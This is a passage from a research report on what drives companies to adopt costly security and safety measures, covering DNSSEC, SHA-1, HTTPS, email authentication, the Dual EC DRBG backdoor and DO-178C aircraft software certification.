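APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that worldwide in 2025, only 7% of domains had a complete chain and 36% of lookups went through a system that checked signatures. More than 60% of .nl domains now have DNSSEC, while SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled* gives a figure of about 5% for .com domains in 2024. The .com figure rose by roughly four percentage points in eight years without a general discount, while the tools became much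 easier to use. If cost explains adoption, we would expect some rise, but easier tools alone have increased adoption far less than a discount of a few cents per domain did in the Netherlands.

### The retirement of SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function, a calculation that reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. A certificate authority signs the fingerprint of a website's certificate rather than the certificate itself. If an attacker can produce a harmless certificate and a forged one with the same fingerprint, the authority's signature on the harmless one will also be valid for the forged one.

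Cryptographers showed in 2005 that finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash was easier than it should have been. NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, then extended the deadline to the end of 2013. A replacement, SHA-256, was already available. In February 2014, the internet survey company Netcraft found that more than nine in ten of the web's certificates still used SHA-1, including one that NIST was using.

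Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would reject SHA-1 certificates from 2017. In September 2014 Google announced that Chrome would act much sooner, starting within weeks to downgrade the padlock symbol on sites whose SHA-1 certificates lasted into 2017 and adding stronger warnings over the next two versions. A site owner could no longer avoid the problem by buying a three-year certificate. By October 2016, SHA-1 certificates accounted for less than 1% of Firefox's encrypted connections, according to Mozilla.

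Netcraft counted certificates and Mozilla counted connections, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but that difference can't explain so large a fall. This case is close to the ideal test of enforcement, in which the same organisations refuse a safeguard and later accept it at much the same overhead. NIST's rule bound only federal agencies, so for most websites it was just advice, whereas a browser warning could drive away customers.

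Other changes probably helped, but the timing suggests that the browsers caused most of the switching. Older versions of Windows XP couldn't read the new certificates, but Microsoft stopped supporting XP in April 2014, and switching cut off fewer visitors each year. Researchers kept lowering their estimates of what an attack would cost. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates in 2016 under a rule agreed with the browser makers, which left site owners with no choice when they renewed.

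In 2016, Mozilla allowed the payment company Worldpay a few new SHA-1 certificates because thousands of its card terminals still couldn't use SHA-256. A gatekeeper can grant such exceptions when complying would be unusually expensive for one company.

### HTTPS, with three causes at once

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Until the mid-2010s, most sites did not use it, partly because certificates cost money and somebody had to install and renew them.

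| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google ranks HTTPS sites slightly higher in search results | reward |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opens to the public with free, automated certificates | lower cost |
| January 2017 | Chrome labels unencrypted pages that ask for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" | penalty |
| July 2018 | Chrome puts the label on every unencrypted page | penalty |

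According to Firefox data published by Let's Encrypt, HTTPS accounted for just under 40% of page loads when the service opened, 46% at the start of 2017, 67% by the end of that year and 77% by the end of 2018. The fastest growth followed Chrome's first warning labels. But Let's Encrypt was expanding at the same time, and hosting companies were using it to encrypt all their customers' sites at once, so the cause can't be determined from the timing alone.

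Measurement studies can narrow this down only slightly. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues (2017) used data from Chrome and Firefox to show that HTTPS had spread widely, but the data record whether a page was encrypted, not why its owner made the change. Maarten Aertsen and colleagues (2017) examined the certificates that Let's Encrypt issued in its first year. They found that Let's Encrypt was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market, and that three hosting companies accounted for almost half the domains it served. This is good evidence that low cost mattered for small sites and that many of their owners got encryption by default, but it doesn't show how many would have bought a certificate to avoid Chrome's label without Let's Encrypt.

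The fee was probably not the main obstacle, since StartCom had offered free basic certificates for years. Site owners had to request and install those certificates by hand, however, and Let's Encrypt removed most of that labour as well as the fee. Google said at the start that its ranking boost for encrypted sites affected fewer than 1% of searches. Site owners who depended on search traffic might still have taken it seriously, but no known study of this period separates its effect from that of other influences.

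### Gmail and Yahoo's rules for senders

Anyone can put a false sender address on an email. Three standards make this harder. SPF lists the machines that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a signature to each message, and DMARC checks that the result matches the address the reader sees. DMARC also lets a domain's owner specify what should happen to messages that fail. All three existed by 2015, but many senders ignored at least one.

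In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would need to use three email authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, from February 2024. Google's rule covered anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, and in April it began to reject some of the mail that didn't comply. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. That drop includes messages from senders who adopted the standards and from any who stopped sending.

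SIDN's yearly counts allow a rough check, because they also cover another pair of email standards, STARTTLS with DANE, which protect messages on their way to a domain's mail server. SIDN had offered registrars payments for both groups of standards, but the new rules didn't require DANE.

| Year | Change in .nl domains with SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Change in .nl domains with STARTTLS and DANE |
|---|---|---|
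| 2022 | +24% | +47% |
| 2023 | +0.4% | +1% |
| 2024 | +13% | −4% |
| 2025 | +8% | −13% |

Adoption of both groups of standards stalled in 2023. In 2024, it began to grow again only for the standards that Gmail and Yahoo required, as the enforcement explanation predicts. However, adoption of both groups had grown faster in 2022, before the companies announced any rules, so a large hosting company or a change in SIDN's payments can evidently affect the totals just as much.

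The rules also accept a DMARC policy of "none", with which a sender asks receiving companies to deliver failed messages as usual. A sender can therefore comply without asking anyone to block forgeries of its address. CSC's *Domain Security Report* found that 80% of the world's 2,000 largest companies had DMARC in 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many asked receivers to stop forgeries.

### Endorsement without payment or penalty

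The Dutch public sector comes closest to adopting DNSSEC on endorsement alone. APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018), by the Dutch civil servant Rene Bakker, reports that most public and semi-public bodies had signed their domains, while banks had almost completely ignored DNSSEC. Registrars could earn the same discount on both groups' domains. The government's adopt-or-explain list was a mild form of enforcement for public bodies. Banks had seen few attacks that DNSSEC would have prevented. Bakker also describes an unwritten understanding that banks don't compete on security, so no bank felt pressure to act while its rivals did nothing.

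A small survey from August 2026 suggests the same. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* reports DNSSEC on 33.8% of a sample of government domains outside the US mandate and on 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains. Its author, Ramil Mastiyev, thinks that governments treat signing as routine hygiene. But some of those governments may have binding rules of their own, and the survey covered only 905 domains in twelve sectors.

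Internet providers are another possible case. They gain no revenue from checking signatures, and Bakker put the cost for a large provider at €200,000–300,000, plus about €50 for each call from a customer who couldn't reach a site with faulty signatures. Henneke found the biggest providers too large to care about SIDN's incentives. KPN still turned on checking for all its customers in 2020. By then the risk of such failures was much lower, because SIDN's monitoring had helped reduce the share of faulty domains from about 4% to 0.0012%. KPN's main rival, VodafoneZiggo, still hadn't turned on checking in December 2022.

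The DNSSEC case therefore suggests that price matters more than endorsement, since small payments succeeded where years of official encouragement had not. The SHA-1 case supports enforcement, as do the sender rules, though on weaker evidence. HTTPS supports some combination of price and enforcement. None of the four cases shows endorsement producing widespread adoption by itself. Endorsed standards still helped the registries and browser makers, who needed an agreed definition of what to reward or punish.

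All these safeguards were fairly cheap, though, at least for a company that could automate them. The failure of endorsement is more striking as a result, because organisations ignored official advice even when following it would have cost them little. The success of discounts and warnings is also only weak evidence that either could persuade a company to accept a safeguard that doubled its costs.

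## Dual EC, a slow and insecure standard that was adopted

Dual EC DRBG is a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006, although it was far slower than the alternatives and probably contained a back door (a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it bypass the protection). The security company RSA and the network equipment maker Juniper both made it the default in products. But the companies had other incentives besides NIST's approval, and most products that included Dual EC probably never ran it. These facts weaken what would otherwise be the best evidence so far that endorsement can persuade companies to accept a high overhead, even for something that makes them less safe.

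### How the generator works

Encryption programs need numbers that nobody can guess, mainly as secret keys. A computer can gather only a little true randomness, so a generator stretches it into a long series of numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's state, the secret number it is working from, can calculate every number it produces afterwards.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a way of adding points on such a curve, so *s*P means P added to itself *s* times. Computing *s*P is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from P and *s*P to *s*. When the state is *s*, the generator does two things:

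- It computes *s*Q, takes the horizontal coordinate of that point and outputs 30 of its 32 bytes.
- It computes *s*P, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the next state.

Now suppose that an attacker knows the number *d* for which P = *d*Q. The attacker sees one output and tries all 65,536 possible values of the two missing bytes, one of which gives the point *s*Q. Multiplying that point by *d* gives

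*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P

and the horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the next state. The attacker can confirm the guess against the generator's next output, and can then predict all the later ones. Web connections make this practical because a server sends some random numbers openly and uses others as secret keys.

The NSA supplied the points, and whoever chose them could have known *d* by picking it first and calculating one point from the other. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an October 2004 email exchange in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, which would be the secret an attacker needs. He added that the NSA had rejected an alternative way of generating Q that would have made this secret much harder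 to know, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss the idea publicly.

Nobody outside the NSA has shown that it kept *d*. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) therefore tested the attack by replacing the official points with their own. Using 16 processors, they broke a connection made with one version of RSA's software in at most about two seconds, and a connection made with another version in about an hour.

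### A hundredfold overhead on a small task

NIST's standard offered three other generators, which use faster operations such as hash functions, and NIST acknowledged in the standard that Dual EC was slower. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said in 2007 that it was about 1,000 times slower, according to GCN (2013), and Bernstein and his colleagues write of "thousands of times". Checkoway and his colleagues give the lowest estimate, about 100 times slower with all known optimisations. That is an overhead of about 9,900%, compared with the 10% that software companies supposedly tolerate for memory defences.

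The overall slowdown is much smaller, because most programs spend little of their time generating random numbers. For example, a server using the Java version of RSA's software needs 92 random bytes to open a typical connection, which Dual EC generates with 13 multiplications of curve points. On the researchers' test processor, each multiplication took about 171 microseconds with code based on a common library and 6 microseconds with their own optimised code. Dual EC therefore adds between 0.08 and 2.2 milliseconds to a connection. A visitor wouldn't notice even the longer delay, but the owner of a busy server might, since opening the connection otherwise takes only about as long as three such multiplications.

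Dual EC's supporters said that it offered better security in exchange for its slowness. In slides from 2004, Johnson promised "increased assurance", and according to an internal draft, the generator would rely on the same well-studied mathematical problem as widely used signing and key-agreement methods. But in March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its outputs were measurably biased. Two researchers based in the Netherlands improved the attack in May and concluded that there were "no reasons to use this generator". NIST published the standard in June without correcting the bias.

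Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. Schneier then advised people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

### How it reached products

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that he had asked for Dual EC to be included in the standard so that his agency could use it. He said he told the standard's developers that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow". He expected its slowness to limit adoption even after NIST had endorsed it. George was defending his agency years later, so his account may be self-serving.

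Many companies that sell cryptographic products to the US government need FIPS validation, in which an accredited laboratory tests the product against NIST's standards. Validation gave companies a reason to include one of the four approved generators, but any of them would do. NIST's standard explained how users could generate their own points for Dual EC, which might have closed the back door, but NIST would validate only versions that used the official points.

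RSA made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, a library of encryption code that other companies built into their products. Reuters (2013), citing two sources familiar with the contract, reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do this. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue the previous year. The extra computation Dual EC required was done mostly on the machines of RSA's customers and their users.

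RSA denied ever signing a contract with the intention of weakening its products, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). The denial doesn't contradict the report of a payment, and several current and former employees told Reuters that government officials had misled the company about the generator's safety. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the market for RSA's encryption tools was increasingly limited to the federal government and its suppliers, and that making Dual EC the default allowed RSA to meet certification requirements. His account explains why RSA wanted an approved generator, but not why it chose the slowest of the four.

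The order of events also weakens the endorsement explanation. Reuters reports that RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST approved it, and that the NSA then cited early use within the government to argue for approval. NIST's endorsement therefore can't have caused RSA's original decision, although RSA may have expected the endorsement.

RSA's customers could adopt the generator without choosing it. In a statement published by CERT/CC, a centre that tracks software vulnerabilities, the security company McAfee said that three of its products used Dual EC. McAfee had used the BSAFE library partly because its existing certification made McAfee's own products easier to certify.

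### How many products used it

In August 2013 NIST's list contained 401 validated implementations of the standard's generators. According to GCN, 66 of them included Dual EC, and only six of those had no other generator. About five in six implementations therefore left Dual EC out. The four generators had much the same endorsement and validation but differed greatly in speed, so this is some evidence that Dual EC's slowness limited its adoption. Companies may also have avoided Dual EC because of the suspected back door.

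Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* later referred to hundreds of certified implementations, a larger number that may include repeated certifications of the same code. Neither figure measures how many products ran the generator.

| Software | Role of Dual EC | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE, Java version | default | 720 servers identified in an internet scan |
| BSAFE, C version | default | no way to identify it in the scan |
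| Windows | optional | 2.7 million servers identified, but few are likely to have switched it on |
| OpenSSL, certified module | optional | a bug prevented it from running |
| Juniper ScreenOS 6.2 and 6.3 | default, through a programming error | built into firewalls from 2008 |

The scan by Checkoway and colleagues received usable replies from 21.8 million servers, so the 720 were about 0.003% of them. The real share could be larger, because the scan missed the C version of BSAFE and programs that don't run on public web servers.

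OpenSSL is one of the most widely used encryption libraries. Its certified module passed validation even though its Dual EC generator shut down as soon as anyone tried to use it. Some companies may have fixed the bug privately, but most users of the module evidently never ran the generator. This is close to symbolic adoption, although OpenSSL's developers don't seem to have intended that. We therefore can't infer from this case how much overhead the module's users would tolerate.

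### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, in October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. Among other uses, the firewalls created encrypted links between offices. The federal government was one of Juniper's customers.

Juniper took two precautions. It replaced the official Q with its own, and it meant to use Dual EC only to supply starting values for an older generator called X9.31. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that the second precaution never worked. Two parts of the program shared a counter, and the Dual EC part set it to its final value. The program therefore skipped the loop that should have run X9.31, and the firewall used raw output from Dual EC.

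The same release lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, some of the random numbers that the firewalls sent unencrypted, which revealed enough of Dual EC's output for the attack. The firewalls also began generating those numbers in advance, which may have hidden some of Dual EC's slowness from users by shortening the wait at the start of a connection.

By September 2012 somebody had broken into Juniper's source code and replaced the company's Q with another. Anyone who knew the *d* for the new Q could decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper announced the intrusion in December 2015. Its first patch restored the earlier Q, and the company did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' findings.

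Validation doesn't explain why Juniper chose Dual EC. The laboratory that validated ScreenOS had certified X9.31, which Juniper could have kept alone, and failed to notice that the firewall never ran it. Juniper's version of Dual EC was ineligible for validation anyway because it used the company's own Q. Endorsement seems the most likely remaining cause, but Juniper repeatedly declined to explain its decision. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing former employees and a US official, that the Defense Department had insisted on Dual EC and tied some future contracts to it. If so, Juniper was responding to a gatekeeper, as companies did when Chrome began to warn visitors about sites with old certificates.

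Dual EC is therefore weaker evidence for the endorsement explanation than it first appears. RSA was reportedly paid to adopt it and Juniper was reportedly threatened with the loss of contracts, while most companies that had only NIST's approval to consider chose a faster generator. But NIST's endorsement probably still mattered, because it made Dual EC eligible for validation and gave RSA and Juniper a respectable reason to keep using a generator that independent experts had condemned. The NSA probably could not have persuaded either company to adopt a slow, biased and obscure generator that was in no standard.

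### Withdrawal and NIST's reputation

In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the agency had deliberately weakened a 2006 standard. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment, and RSA told its customers to stop using the generator. The following April, NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from a draft revision of the standard, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence. It published the final version in June 2015. According to ITPro, the NSA's former research director has since called the agency's support for Dual EC "regrettable".

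RSA kept Dual EC in BSAFE for six years despite experts' warnings, then acted within weeks of the leak. NIST changed its advice just as the press was accusing the NSA of sabotage, so RSA might have acted to protect its reputation even if NIST had said nothing. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that companies pay more attention to a standards body than to independent researchers.

NIST also reviewed how it develops cryptographic standards. In February 2014 it published a draft of its procedures for public comment and asked its main advisory committee to examine them. It could not stop consulting the NSA, because a 1987 law requires the two to work together. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) write in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that the affair made some governments and companies more eager to have their own standards, but that NIST regained the trust of cryptographers abroad. Web companies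 adopted NIST's post-quantum key agreement early, which suggests that they also still trusted its judgement.

### Endorsing the wrong measure

If a standards body can get companies to tolerate more overhead, it can do so for a harmful measure as well as a useful one. Companies rely most on its judgement when they can't assess a measure themselves, which is also when they are least likely to notice a mistake. Any engineer could have measured how slow Dual EC was, but no test of its output could reveal whether somebody knew *d*. The promise of "increased assurance" also made the slowness seem necessary for better security.

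NIST also relied on the judgement of others. In the internal draft that explained Dual EC's security, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help from specialists, including some at the NSA. Companies that trusted NIST's judgement of the generator were therefore partly trusting the NSA, which had designed it.

Validation then made the mistake harder to correct. Companies that replaced the suspect points would have lost validation for the generator. When OpenSSL's developers decided to remove Dual EC from their certified module, they faced an expensive new round of certification.

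## Certification of aircraft software

Aircraft software companies accept an unusual amount of checking under DO-178C, which regulators recommend and can in practice enforce. In a 1999 survey, people in the industry were asked what their companies would do without the requirements of the previous version. Most said their companies would keep up their quality assurance, but 71% of those with relevant experience said their companies would greatly reduce or drop the most controversial test.

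### Levels and objectives

RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, developed DO-178C with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, trace it to a first version from 1982. A complete rewrite, DO-178B, followed in 1992, and DO-178C updated it in 2011.

Before applying the standard, engineers work out the worst thing that could happen to the aircraft if the software went wrong. This determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives its developers must meet.

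| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | 30 | every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | hazardous | 69 | 18 | every outcome of every decision |
| C | major | 62 | 5 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | 2 | no minimum |
| E | none | 0 | 0 | no minimum |

A typical objective is that the program's requirements are accurate and consistent. An independent check is done by someone other than the author. The levels keep the average overhead down, because companies need the strictest checks only for software that could cause a crash.

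### A voluntary standard with a gatekeeper

The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the safety regulations. A company that chooses this way must follow it in full. The European regulator, EASA, has the same policy in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which adds that any alternative must provide equivalent safety and have the agency's approval.

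A manufacturer can't sell an airliner without the regulator's approval, so a company that rejects the DO-178C standard still has to prove its software safe. It would have to devise its own method and persuade officials to accept it, perhaps delaying a finished aircraft. For most companies, following the standard is probably cheaper. The law forces companies to spend some money on certification, and the regulator's endorsement of the standard mainly determines how they spend it.

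Widespread use of DO-178C is therefore not evidence that endorsement alone makes companies tolerate more overhead. A company following the standard when no regulator could stop it from selling its product would be clearer evidence.

### How the Level A coverage test works

The most disputed objective, which applies only to Level A, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic. A condition is a single true-or-false statement, and a decision combines one or more conditions to determine what the program does next. The tests must make every condition and every decision come out both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the others stay the same.

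Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the pilot has pulled the lever (A) and either the wheels are spinning (B) or the aircraft's weight is on them (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)", and four tests are enough.

| Test | A | B | C | Reverse thrust allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

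Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Trying every combination would take eight tests.

Level B requires weaker coverage, with only one "yes" and one "no", which tests 1 and 2 provide. If a programmer had forgotten C and written "A and B", the program would pass both tests. It would fail test 4, because it would block reverse thrust when it should allow it.

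Hayhurst and Veerhusen show in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that *n* conditions joined only by "and" or only by "or" need *n* + 1 tests. Ten conditions therefore need 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Engineers are supposed to write their tests from the requirements and only then measure the coverage. If a condition never affected an outcome in those tests, they have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the program may contain unnecessary code.

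### What certification costs

Most published cost figures come from people who sell certification services. Hilderman, in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, estimates that the standard raises initial software engineering costs by 25–40%. His company sells training and advice on certification, so he has reason to present the cost as manageable with expert help. His figures also don't quite fit together. He says that Level D costs 15% more than ordinary business software of medium quality, and that Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D. Level C would then cost

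1.15 × 1.35 = 1.55

times as much as the ordinary software. That is an overhead of 55%, well above his general range.

In an earlier interview, when he worked for another supplier, Hilderman told Electronic Design that new suppliers expected the previous version of the standard to add 50–100% to development costs, while experienced ones expected 20%. The difference may be due partly to skill and partly to starting point, since a company that already writes down its requirements and reviews its code has less to add.

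*ESBMC* estimates a cost of roughly $100 per line, which covers writing the code as well as certifying it. If certification adds 40%, the same line would cost about $71 without it. The high price of aircraft software may therefore be due more to the difficulty of the work than to the certification standard.

Independent figures on the cost of certification are scarce because companies rarely publish details of their testing. In one Level A project, a widely used cost model's estimate of the effort was off by 40%. Even an accurate total would not show how much certification added, since nobody develops the same flight software a second time without it.

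### What companies would do without the rule

The best independent evidence comes from a survey that the FAA sponsored after companies complained about the cost of certification. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports replies from 300 people at US companies that worked with DO-178B. The questions covered the cost and value of several practices, and how much effort the company would put into each if the standard didn't require it.

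| Practice | Called the cost substantial or worse | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do as much, or almost as much, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 57–79% | 73% |
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Independent checks | 48% | 82% | 59% |
| MC/DC | 75% | 48% | 24% |

Quality assurance here means checking that developers followed their approved plans. The range covers three separate objectives. Traceability means linking each requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it. Only people with Level A experience answered the questions about MC/DC.

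DO-178B included all four practices, and the same regulator enforced them, so the differences in the last column must have other causes. Cost is one, since MC/DC was the most expensive practice and the one respondents were least willing to keep. But more respondents called traceability expensive than said the same of independent checks, and more would have kept traceability. Apparently the firm's own benefit from traceability, *b* in the adoption inequality, was large enough to cover much of the overhead *c*.

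Companies therefore didn't need a regulator to make them accept most of the overhead of the three more popular practices. The rule made a clear difference for MC/DC. Of the respondents, 61% said their companies would do substantially less of it without the rule, and 10% said their companies would drop it. This fits the enforcement explanation, but respondents were considering a case with neither endorsement nor enforcement, so their answers don't separate the two effects. The answers are also predictions, and respondents may have hoped to get an unpopular rule relaxed.

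Enforcement may also have made some practices cheaper. Respondents with more experience of DO-178B reported lower costs for independent checks, and those whose companies had won many approvals reported lower costs for quality assurance. Hayhurst and her colleagues suggest that companies with many approvals could spread the cost of staff and systems over several projects. Without a requirement, a company might never have done enough of this work to learn to do it cheaply.

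### What the coverage test found on a satellite

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, measured what MC/DC added to the testing of a real program, about 6,000 lines of code that controlled the orientation of the scientific satellite HETE-2. Leveson had also worked on the survey, but neither researcher sold certification. They first tested whether the program did what its specification required, then measured the coverage and wrote more tests to cover what the first tests had missed.

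The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Since the original tests took the other 60%, the coverage work made testing about two thirds longer. It added a smaller percentage to the whole project, because testing was only part of the work.

The extra tests found errors that the original ones had missed. In one, the code for handling a faulty magnetic sensor could itself crash the program. Another appeared after the programmers changed how the software recorded whether the solar panels were open. Some of the code still used the old notation, so the satellite would have used the wrong figures for how its mass was distributed. The effect was too small to show up in the earlier tests.

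These findings support measuring coverage in general more strongly than they support MC/DC, the measure required at Level A. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that only MC/DC would have revealed, and that problem would have done no damage. A weaker measure could also have caught the solar panel error, though only because of how the programmers happened to write that line.

On this program, MC/DC was also not much harder to achieve than the weaker kind of coverage. Only 11% of its decisions had more than one condition, and the two measures are the same for the rest. The programmers had nested simple decisions inside one another, a style that Dupuy and Leveson thought prone to errors. Companies can use this style to reduce the cost of MC/DC without improving their software. Later experiments showed that tests satisfying MC/DC on a simplified version of a program catch fewer errors than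 tests satisfying it on a more complex version.

Of the survey respondents with Level A experience, 71% said that they had rarely or never found errors with MC/DC. But among the 116 people who had found any, 21 said that some were critical to safety. A company deciding whether to accept the overhead may care more about a rare error that could bring down an aircraft than about many harmless ones.

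### Whether certification buys only paperwork

Critics object that certification produces documents rather than safety, and the survey gives them some support. Hayhurst and her colleagues report that 55% of respondents had to update documents near the end of a project even though the changes affected neither the product's safety nor its maintenance. In most of those cases, the updates delayed approval.

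Holloway and Graydon give the best answer to this objection. DO-178C lists what developers must do but mostly doesn't explain why doing it should make anybody confident in the software. Holloway and Graydon therefore reconstructed the reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a conclusion to the evidence for it.

The argument for accepting Level D software is that its main requirements correctly express what the aircraft needs and the finished program satisfies them. The argument also includes reasons to trust the evidence, such as adequate planning, checks on the testing itself and records that identify each version. Level C adds detailed requirements and a software design between the main requirements and the program. Level B adds more independent checking, and Level A adds still more, along with stricter test coverage.

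According to this argument, some documents that seem pointless have a purpose. If nobody recorded which version of the software the engineers tested, the results might belong to a different program from the one on the aircraft. The record itself isn't symbolic, although a company that produced it without doing the test would be engaging in symbolic adoption.

The reconstruction also reveals weaknesses. Holloway and Graydon found it hard to discern why the standard takes particular evidence to support a particular conclusion, and found that the argument relies heavily on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the whole system. This reliance matters because testing a program against its requirements doesn't show whether those requirements are safe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software largely did what its requirements specified, but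 those requirements allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor.

DO-178C gives companies good reason to do real work, but nobody has measured how much each objective improves safety. A standards body can get companies to accept more overhead even when it doesn't know which parts are worth the cost.

### The same test at NASA and in SQLite

The FAA doesn't certify the software on NASA's spacecraft, so NASA sets its own rules. NASA's *SWE-219* requires full MC/DC for every software component that a project identifies as safety-critical. NASA introduced the requirement in the 2022 revision of its software rules, 30 years after DO-178B. Its researchers had by then studied MC/DC for more than two decades, and individual projects may have used it before it became compulsory across the agency.

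NASA's managers can waive the requirement if a project gives a good reason. According to NASA's guidance, full coverage can be extremely difficult to achieve for commercial operating systems such as VxWorks, so NASA often accepts the supplier's certification and testing instead. Even NASA, which can impose the test on itself, therefore limits the overhead it will accept.

SQLite, a small database program that runs on most phones and in most browsers, comes closer to endorsement without enforcement. No regulator requires its developers to test it to aircraft standards. Its creator, Richard Hipp, said in an interview that he learned about DO-178B from the avionics company Rockwell Collins. He then spent about a year of 60-hour weeks bringing SQLite up to full MC/DC, after which, he said, bug reports from Android phones stopped.

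Hipp accepted a large development overhead although nobody could punish him for refusing. The aviation standard gave him a demanding target that he might not have found otherwise. But he also had an unusually strong reason of his own, because a small team supports billions of copies of SQLite and every bug takes up the team's time. The team also earns money from companies that need reliable software. Most developers have heard far less about MC/DC, and far fewer people depend on their programs, so Hipp's example doesn't show what a general recommendation would achieve.

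### Railway proof and Common Criteria

Formal verification goes further than testing. Engineers write a precise description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every input the description covers. If the description is wrong or incomplete, the program can still have faults despite the proof. Writing the description and the proof has traditionally taken much more effort than testing.

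The European railway software standard, EN 50128, highly recommends formal proof for software at its two most demanding safety levels. A company that uses another method has to justify its choice, which makes the recommendation a little stronger than pure endorsement. Many suppliers have still relied mainly on testing.

The best-known railway proof also came before the standard, EN 50128, which appeared in 2001. The driverless trains that began running on line 14 of the Paris Métro in 1998 used safety software developed with a formal process called the B method. Patrick Behm and colleagues reported in 1999 that the supplier, Matra, had proved more than 27,000 mathematical statements about the software and had dropped unit testing, the separate testing of small parts of a program, for the software it had proved. RATP, which runs the Métro, had already used proof to check an earlier signalling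 system, so its knowledge as a buyer probably mattered more than the standard's later recommendation.

Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating the security of computer products, shows how much government backing can achieve. Independent laboratories examine a product at one of seven levels, and the highest requires formal methods. From 2002, US policy required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems. Many suppliers obtained certificates at the low and middle levels, but few products reached the highest two. Buyers outside government often didn't ask for a certificate.

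Smart card chips are an exception, as suppliers routinely have them evaluated at fairly high levels. Governments demand this for chips in passports, and European law requires evaluation for some electronic signature devices. So suppliers accepted more overhead under the same standard when buyers insisted. However, chips are small and sell in the millions, so the evaluation also adds much less to the price of each one.

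### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in December 2011, explains how developers of aircraft software can replace some tests with proofs. A developer who proves that a part of the program meets its detailed requirements doesn't also have to test that part against them. Since proofs have no test coverage to measure, the developer must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. The developer must still run some tests on the real hardware.

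Airbus replaced unit tests with formal proofs for some of the software on its A380 airliner, as Jean Souyris and colleagues described in 2009. It got this approved under DO-178B, which allowed alternative methods but gave little guidance on them. In 2013 Yannick Moy and colleagues, including an Airbus engineer, called proof a "cost-effective alternative to testing" at both Airbus and Dassault Aviation. These are companies' accounts of their own projects, and they cover only parts of the software that suited the method.

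DO-333 can't have caused Airbus to adopt proof, because it was published after Airbus had shown that the method worked. A standards body likewise endorsed bounds checks in C++ after a company had shown that they worked. The supplement may have helped other companies, which no longer have to negotiate the use of proof from scratch. But a company has to satisfy the regulator whether it uses proofs or tests, so cost and skill are likely to determine which it chooses.

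Practitioners give similar reasons in surveys. Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 people who work on critical software and found that many intended to use formal methods more. Respondents considered the methods useful but hard to use. The main obstacles included a lack of skills and difficulty with large programs. Hubert Garavel and colleagues (2020) asked 130 experts what limits adoption in industry, and the most common answer was that engineers lack training. Most also complained about the quality of academic tools.

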